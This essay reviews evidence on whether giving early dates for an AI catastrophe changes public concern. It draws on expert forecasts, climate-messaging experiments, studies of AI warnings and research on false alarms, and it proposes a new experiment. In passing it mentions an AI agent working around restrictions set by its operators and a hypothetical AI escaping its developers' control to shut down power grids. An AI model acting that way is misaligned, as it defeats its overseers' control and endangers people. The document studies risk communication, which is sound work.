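They disagree even about when AI will match human ability in every area, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Company leaders have tended to give early dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. The average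 expert in the study Gizmodo describes expected slower progress.

Experts' forecasts, however, have changed considerably. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the equivalent date was 2060. The exact date deserves little weight when the estimate can move by 13 years from one survey to the next.

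Even short-term forecasts of AI progress can go out of date while the survey collecting them is still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Participants estimated how long a task AI would be able to complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a person. When the survey began on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

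These dates are forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities. For a catastrophe to happen, somebody would also have to misuse the AI, or it would have to pursue harmful aims of its own, and in either case the safeguards would have to fail. Suppose two people agree that there is a 50 percent chance of AGI before 2030, but one thinks that such an AI would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and the other thinks 30 percent. The first should put the risk of a catastrophe from an AGI built before 2030 at 1 percent, and the second at 15 percent.

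Experts differ at least as much on this second question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. The Forecasting Research Institute found, however, that experts and superforecasters tended to be more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

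### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, was acting responsibly. Coxon added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Amodei then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to slow down together. Landymore reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported it.

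The one-in-ten estimate puts the danger near in time, but someone who gives it thinks humanity will most likely survive the decade. Spread evenly over those ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year. Listeners can easily miss that survival is the likelier outcome. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, distinguishes talk of risk, which concerns probabilities and procedures, from talk of danger, which concerns blame and things that must never happen. When the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers in 2005 that a "catastrophic meltdown" was unlikely but had become more plausible, he was making a careful statement about risk, but in Parra-Orlandoni's view people heard only the two alarming words.

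Some people concluded that a risk of this size is intolerable whatever the exact date. McKibben (2026), a climate campaigner for decades, argues this in *A human environmentalism*. He writes that serious people, including some who work at the leading AI companies or have just left them, think AI has a real chance of killing most or all of us. He considers anything that realistically threatens billions of lives unconscionable, so he wants society to "pull the plug" while it can. His argument doesn't depend on an early date or a high probability, but it does require the threat to be realistic, which sceptics deny. Common Dreams quotes a milder call from Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" until there are rules on safeguards and testing.

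Others heard such warnings as a sales pitch. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that if a technology seems able to end civilisation, it must also seem able to handle office email. Prominent figures had issued a similar warning in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, since a warning can work as advertising whatever its author intended. But investment would also have grown if AI had just become more useful, so the history doesn't show that fear attracted the money, and whether a warning is true doesn't depend on who profits from it.

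According to Landymore, 26 percent of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. A much larger share, 74 percent, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Almost the same share were concerned about human survival, so many people must have been worried about AI without trusting those who were building it and warning about it.

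A third reaction was to compare the warnings to climate alarm. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) reprints part of an essay by the conservative writer Oren Cass, who finds the warnings similar to the speeches around the 2015 Paris climate conference. Cass rejects Trump's description of AI doom as a "hoax" and thinks both risks are real. Cass thinks the mistake is to argue from a real risk to the end of the world through a chain of weak causal steps, which leaves too little room for practical measures. Cass also admits that he may habitually reject every prediction of cataclysm, which "would serve me poorly" if one were imminent. The comparison is a good reason to examine each step between a powerful AI and a catastrophe, but it can't show that the steps are weak, because AI and the climate could cause harm in entirely different ways.

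A harsher version came from Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical about climate change. Its *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare…* (2026) attacks donors for funding a push for global governance of AI. The complaint has some basis, since Parra-Orlandoni notes that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has been one of the largest supporters of AI safety work since 2015. But the funding that lets people study a danger has no bearing on whether they are right about it.

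Opinion on AI may be starting to divide politically, as opinion on the climate has. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this possibility in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where according to Landymore 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

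Some people who worry about the climate were unhappy for the opposite reason. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a community gathering soon after deadly floods in Nepal. A few people there were anxiously trying to reach contacts in the region, while others crowded round a phone showing the one-in-ten estimate, talking with "excited alarm". Prideaux objects that an imagined disaster was getting more attention than a real one. The AI disaster was hypothetical but would include everyone in the room, while the flood was far away and its victims were strangers to most of them. The AI threat was also new, and novelty can attract attention to a threat at any distance.

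## What the climate experiments imply for presenting AI risk as imminent

The climate experiments can't show how people would react to an early date for an AI catastrophe, but researchers have begun to test messages meant to make other risks feel closer, including some from AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an unusually strong method. Participants answered questions about their lives, and an AI system turned the answers into the opening of a story in which something had gone wrong for them personally. They continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

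In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story about the same subject, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personalised story in standard deviations.

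| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be due to chance) | 0.67 |

Disappointing results in climate research can often be explained by a message too weak to change felt distance. That doesn't account for the result on science funding, where felt closeness rose by 0.80 standard deviations. People who felt one standard deviation closer to the issue were about 0.41 standard deviations more supportive, so if closeness had caused all of that difference, support should have risen by about 0.33. It rose by 0.10 (plausible range -0.05 to 0.24). Either closeness affects support less than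 the correlation suggests, or something else in the exercise lowered support.

Participants' comments suggest two possible versions of the second explanation. Some didn't believe in the 14-month wait, and others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about funding as a policy. Participants in the satellite experiment complained even more about plausibility (one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable"), yet their policy support rose a lot.

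Ashkinaze and colleagues think closeness changes attitudes more when people have not already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and people's views on it were more closely related to their political ideology. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personalised story did raise support, by 0.32 compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, but its effect on the rest was close to zero.

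The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's attitudes were, and they measured policy support with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second. Many people also said they hadn't realised before the satellite story how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. Learning this gives someone a new reason to want satellites protected, whether or not the danger feels closer.

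A campaign is more likely to publish a story than to write one with each member of the public. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that just reading the expert's story raised closeness by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in both experiments. Policy support rose by about 0.13 for satellites and, if anything, fell slightly for science funding.

It's hard to say which of the two subjects AI is more like. Many people have no firm view of when AI will become powerful, but AI has been in the news constantly for years, and opinion about it may be starting to divide along political lines. If the explanation about settled attitudes is right, messages that make AI risk feel close would have worked better a few years ago than they will a few years from now.

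### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

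Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose by 6 points, and 54 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had started with similar views, so the newcomers didn't raise their estimates just because they had started lower.

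These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and even beforehand 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker plainly hoped they would, and 40 people who answered the first survey did not complete the second. Kestin and Soares also did not ask when people expected a catastrophe. The survey is therefore weak evidence that an hour of argument can make extinction seem more likely, and it provides no evidence about the effect of giving an early date.

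### Experiments on warnings about AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the forecast date affects concern about AI, but they studied job loss rather than catastrophe. Their abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read one forecast, that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from legal clerks to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read none. Reading any forecast made people more concerned about job losses, but earlier dates generally didn't raise concern more than later ones. None of the dates changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

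UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that by itself significantly increased worry about losing work. This is odd if nearer threats worry people more, as campaigners assume, because a 50-year-old would be well past retirement by then. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later date more credible. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026, one of the other dates, was less than two years away.

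If the four groups were equal in size, a comparison between two dates had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.16. The experiment is good evidence that the date does not have a large effect, but it would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in the pooled climate experiments.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, which tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants in total. Each participant read either five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate risks, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

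The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. So campaigners who talk about extinction probably aren't reducing concern about bias or lost jobs, at least among people who have just read a few headlines.

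The headlines varied the type of harm but not its date. The survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has a similar limit. Participants received one of four readings at random, one of which was a vivid scenario set in the near future, but the readings also differed in their authors and arguments. No published experiment appears to have varied only the date of an AI catastrophe.

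### Where the comparison with climate change holds

Without such an experiment, campaigners have to judge how far the climate results apply to AI. Both threats are global, experts disagree about when the worst outcomes would arrive, and one person's efforts make no noticeable difference to either. These features probably help explain why messages that make climate change feel closer have so little effect on behaviour that takes effort. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone by 2030 may still see nothing useful to do about it, so low efficacy is likely to be at least as much of a problem for AI as for climate change.

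Climate change has already caused visible damage, and a person who has watched a river flood can imagine it flooding higher, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), contrasts AI risk with nuclear war. When the film *The Day After* alarmed viewers in 1983, many people still remembered bombed cities, and schoolchildren learned about Hiroshima. People who hear warnings about AI have no comparable event to recall, so many may mainly wonder whether a catastrophe could happen at all.

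Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact, which suggests that their doubts are about likelihood. But even this carefully worded survey doesn't fully separate likelihood from timing, because its question covered the next ten years, and someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would also have given a low rating.

An early date could make a catastrophe feel closer in time but less likely. As an invented example, suppose a listener discounts future harm by 3 percent a year. A catastrophe in 2030 then matters to her about 2.4 times as much as the same catastrophe in 2060. If she gives the 2060 forecast a 20 percent chance of being right, the 2030 forecast will worry her more only if she gives it more than about an 8 percent chance. A campaigner who names an early date without explaining why it is plausible could easily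 end up worrying people less. The job-loss experiment, in which the most distant date caused the most reliable worry, is consistent with an effect like this.

People also have more pleasant everyday experience with AI than with climate change. Millions use AI to write emails or plan holidays, and most of the time nothing terrible happens. This could make warnings about AI seem more relevant, because the technology is already on their phones, or absurd, because their own experience of it has mostly been good. The climate experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

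Another difference is that much climate research measures what households do, such as eating less meat or donating money, whereas people who warn about AI catastrophe mostly want laws and treaties that restrict a small number of companies. That might make their task easier, because in several large experiments messages slightly shifted support for climate policies but barely changed behaviour that takes effort. A rule about testing advanced AI also has no obvious monthly cost for most voters, unlike a tax on petrol, so the argument that closeness draws attention to costs applies less to AI.

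Trippenbach and colleagues point out, however, that most people already favour strong regulation of AI but rank it below other issues, so a lack of agreement may not be the main obstacle. A message that raised support from 70 to 72 percent would achieve little if hardly any of those people voted on the issue or contacted a politician about it. The most useful outcome to measure for AI is therefore how much priority people give to the issue, which few of the climate experiments measured.

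### Using present harms to make catastrophe feel near

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which would make them least likely. Each person judged 15 sets. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last.

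The researchers attribute this ranking to how concrete and immediate the messages felt. But the messages described different harms, so distance is only one of many possible reasons for it. Being near was evidently not enough for a message to do well, since messages about inequality and mental health, which are also present concerns, did poorly. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

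The method also forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not whether any would change their minds or get them to sign anything. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked the threat to jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Even if the threat of job loss does move people, they may support policies that do nothing to prevent extinction. Money for retraining and age limits on chatbots won't stop anyone from losing control of an AI system. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms will give AI more political weight and so create demand for broader safeguards. That could happen, but they did not test whether people who become worried about jobs go on to support rules aimed at catastrophe.

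In climate campaigns, the local example is usually a smaller case of the larger danger. This year's flood and the worse floods forecast for 2080 have a common cause, and cutting emissions addresses both. Some present problems with AI relate to catastrophe in a similar way. An AI agent that works around a restriction its operators set is a minor case of people failing to control an AI system, so it is some evidence about the larger risk. A deepfake of a politician isn't evidence about loss of control, because the AI did what its user wanted, though it is relevant to people worried about deliberate misuse. Campaigners who want to use a present harm as a warning of something worse should be able to explain how one could lead to the other.

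### What happens when the date passes

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed climate campaigners' predictions of when catastrophe would come. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the review covered 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43 percent of the 79 did not mention uncertainty.

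Rode and Fischbeck also found that the predicted apocalypse was on average about 20 years away, at 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made later. At most 11 of the 48 predictions that had expired by 2020 were made before 2000, so at least 37 were made later. Some forecasters must therefore have predicted the apocalypse much sooner than the average and others much later.

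Rode and Fischbeck worry that repeated failures make people distrust the underlying science. They reviewed predictions and did not measure trust, so this remains a plausible inference. They also note that people can only observe an apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction. An unbroken record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against extinction forecasts than it would be against forecasts of rain.

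When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster should lose more trust the more confident the forecast was. Suppose someone is evenly split between believing a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent. If ten years pass safely, her confidence in the researcher should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent, because the researcher also thought a safe decade was likely. If the researcher had said 90 percent, her confidence should fall to about 9 percent.

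People may not do this calculation, and may remember the date but forget the odds. In January 2025, Amodei thought that AI surpassing almost all humans was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that a month later his phrase was "possibly by 2026 or 2027". The two phrases express quite different degrees of confidence, but a headline would probably give the same two years for both. Someone who heard the forecast as a date for disaster would also wrongly treat the absence of a disaster by the end of 2027 as evidence against it.

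Evidence on false alarms comes mostly from weather and other natural hazards, and it conflicts. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm reduced people's trust in the warnings. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people played an online game in which they could spend points on protection against extreme seasons. Players whose forecasts tended to give false alarms spent less than players with more accurate forecasts.

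People are often more forgiving of false alarms outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but in surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States, people in areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. A 2015 review also concluded that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods showed no loss of trust after false alarms.

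The response was different in Carnation, a small town in Washington state, where a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus reports that each time the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents who never came. One likely reason for the difference is that a quarter of tornado warnings come true, while all of Carnation's alarms had been false. Warnings of AI catastrophe resemble the siren in this respect, but they come from many people and arrive years apart, so it's hard to know how far the comparison applies.

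Failing to warn also does harm. In the online game, players whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons stopped trusting predictions of a safe season. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people also judged failures to warn of volcanic eruptions more harshly than a false alarm. They later considered the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the expected eruption did not follow. Failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. An AI disaster short of extinction would draw criticism too if nobody had warned about it.

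There is some evidence that stating a probability protects a warning's credibility. In a laboratory experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often people received false alarms. People trusted and followed advice more when it came with a probability. The volcano researchers also note that compliance falls most when people hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. But Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty were less visible online, so a warning that states its uncertainty may keep its credibility but reach fewer people.

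If people who fear a catastrophe within a few years respond to these findings by keeping the date to themselves, listeners would reasonably assume they think there is plenty of time. A researcher who expects powerful and dangerous AI by 2030 but speaks in public only about "the coming decades" misleads people about something they would want to know. It would be just as misleading for a campaigner who expects the danger around 2050 to say 2030 because it sounds more urgent.

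In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people, including AI researchers and local policymakers. They found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. People were more reluctant when the risk was speculative and when nobody else was giving the warning. The researchers suggest letting experts warn anonymously. If experts hold back in this way, the public hears fewer early warnings than experts privately think it should, which is a reason not to treat every wrongly predicted date as an embarrassment.

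### What a campaigner can infer

The best-supported inference is that giving an earlier date won't, by itself, greatly increase support for policy. The pooled climate experiments and the job-loss experiment both support this, though neither was about an AI catastrophe and a small effect is still possible. Campaigners should therefore give the date they honestly forecast rather than one chosen to persuade.

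Campaigners can also be fairly confident that they can raise both extinction and present harms without one displacing the other. The evidence is large and randomised, but it covers only immediate reactions to headlines.

There is moderate support for giving a range of dates with probabilities and explaining what would change the forecast. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* also includes Rode's advice to make small predictions first, so that people can check them. Forecasts about the length of tasks AI can complete could serve this purpose, though people disagree even about these. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

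Targeting newcomers is more speculative. The people who knew least changed most in both the science-funding experiment and the Harvard survey, but the experiment was about another subject and the survey had only 15 such people. Nobody has good evidence on whether giving an early date for an AI catastrophe backfires.

### An experiment on the date alone

Researchers could test this by describing the same harm to every participant, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control and shutting down power grids on several continents. Half would read that experts see a one in ten chance of this by 2030, and the other half that experts see a one in ten chance by 2060. Serious forecasters disagree by decades, so the researchers may be able to quote real forecasts in both versions. They would need to describe the sources in the same way in each.

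Half of each group would also read about a concrete policy, such as a law against releasing the most capable AI models until independent testers have approved them, and would get a simple way to write to their representative. This would show whether an early date helps only when people can act on it. A fifth group, the control, would read about an unrelated subject.

The main outcomes would be support for the law, how high people rank AI among political issues, and whether they write to their representative. The researchers should also ask how soon the danger feels and, separately, how likely people think it is. If a 2030 date makes the danger feel closer but seem less likely, the two effects could cancel out and leave support unchanged. These questions should come last, so that they don't draw attention to the date before people give their views on policy.

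The researchers should repeat all of this about four weeks later, since a law takes much longer than that to pass and an effect that fades within days won't help it. If the effect of the date is as small as the average in the climate experiments, the second survey would again need about 8,700 people in the four groups that read about AI. If 30 percent dropped out in between, the researchers would have to recruit about 12,400, plus the control group. They would need four times as many to show that the policy changes the effect of the date by the same amount. A team that could not afford this might look only for effects of d = 0.1 or more, since about 3,100 people would then be enough to compare the dates.

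The same study could also test how failed predictions affect trust. Each participant would read a few real forecasts about AI that fall due before the second survey, some worded as certainties and others as probabilities. Some would turn out wrong, and the researchers could then compare how much trust people had lost in the forecasters, and in the warning about the power grids, under each wording.
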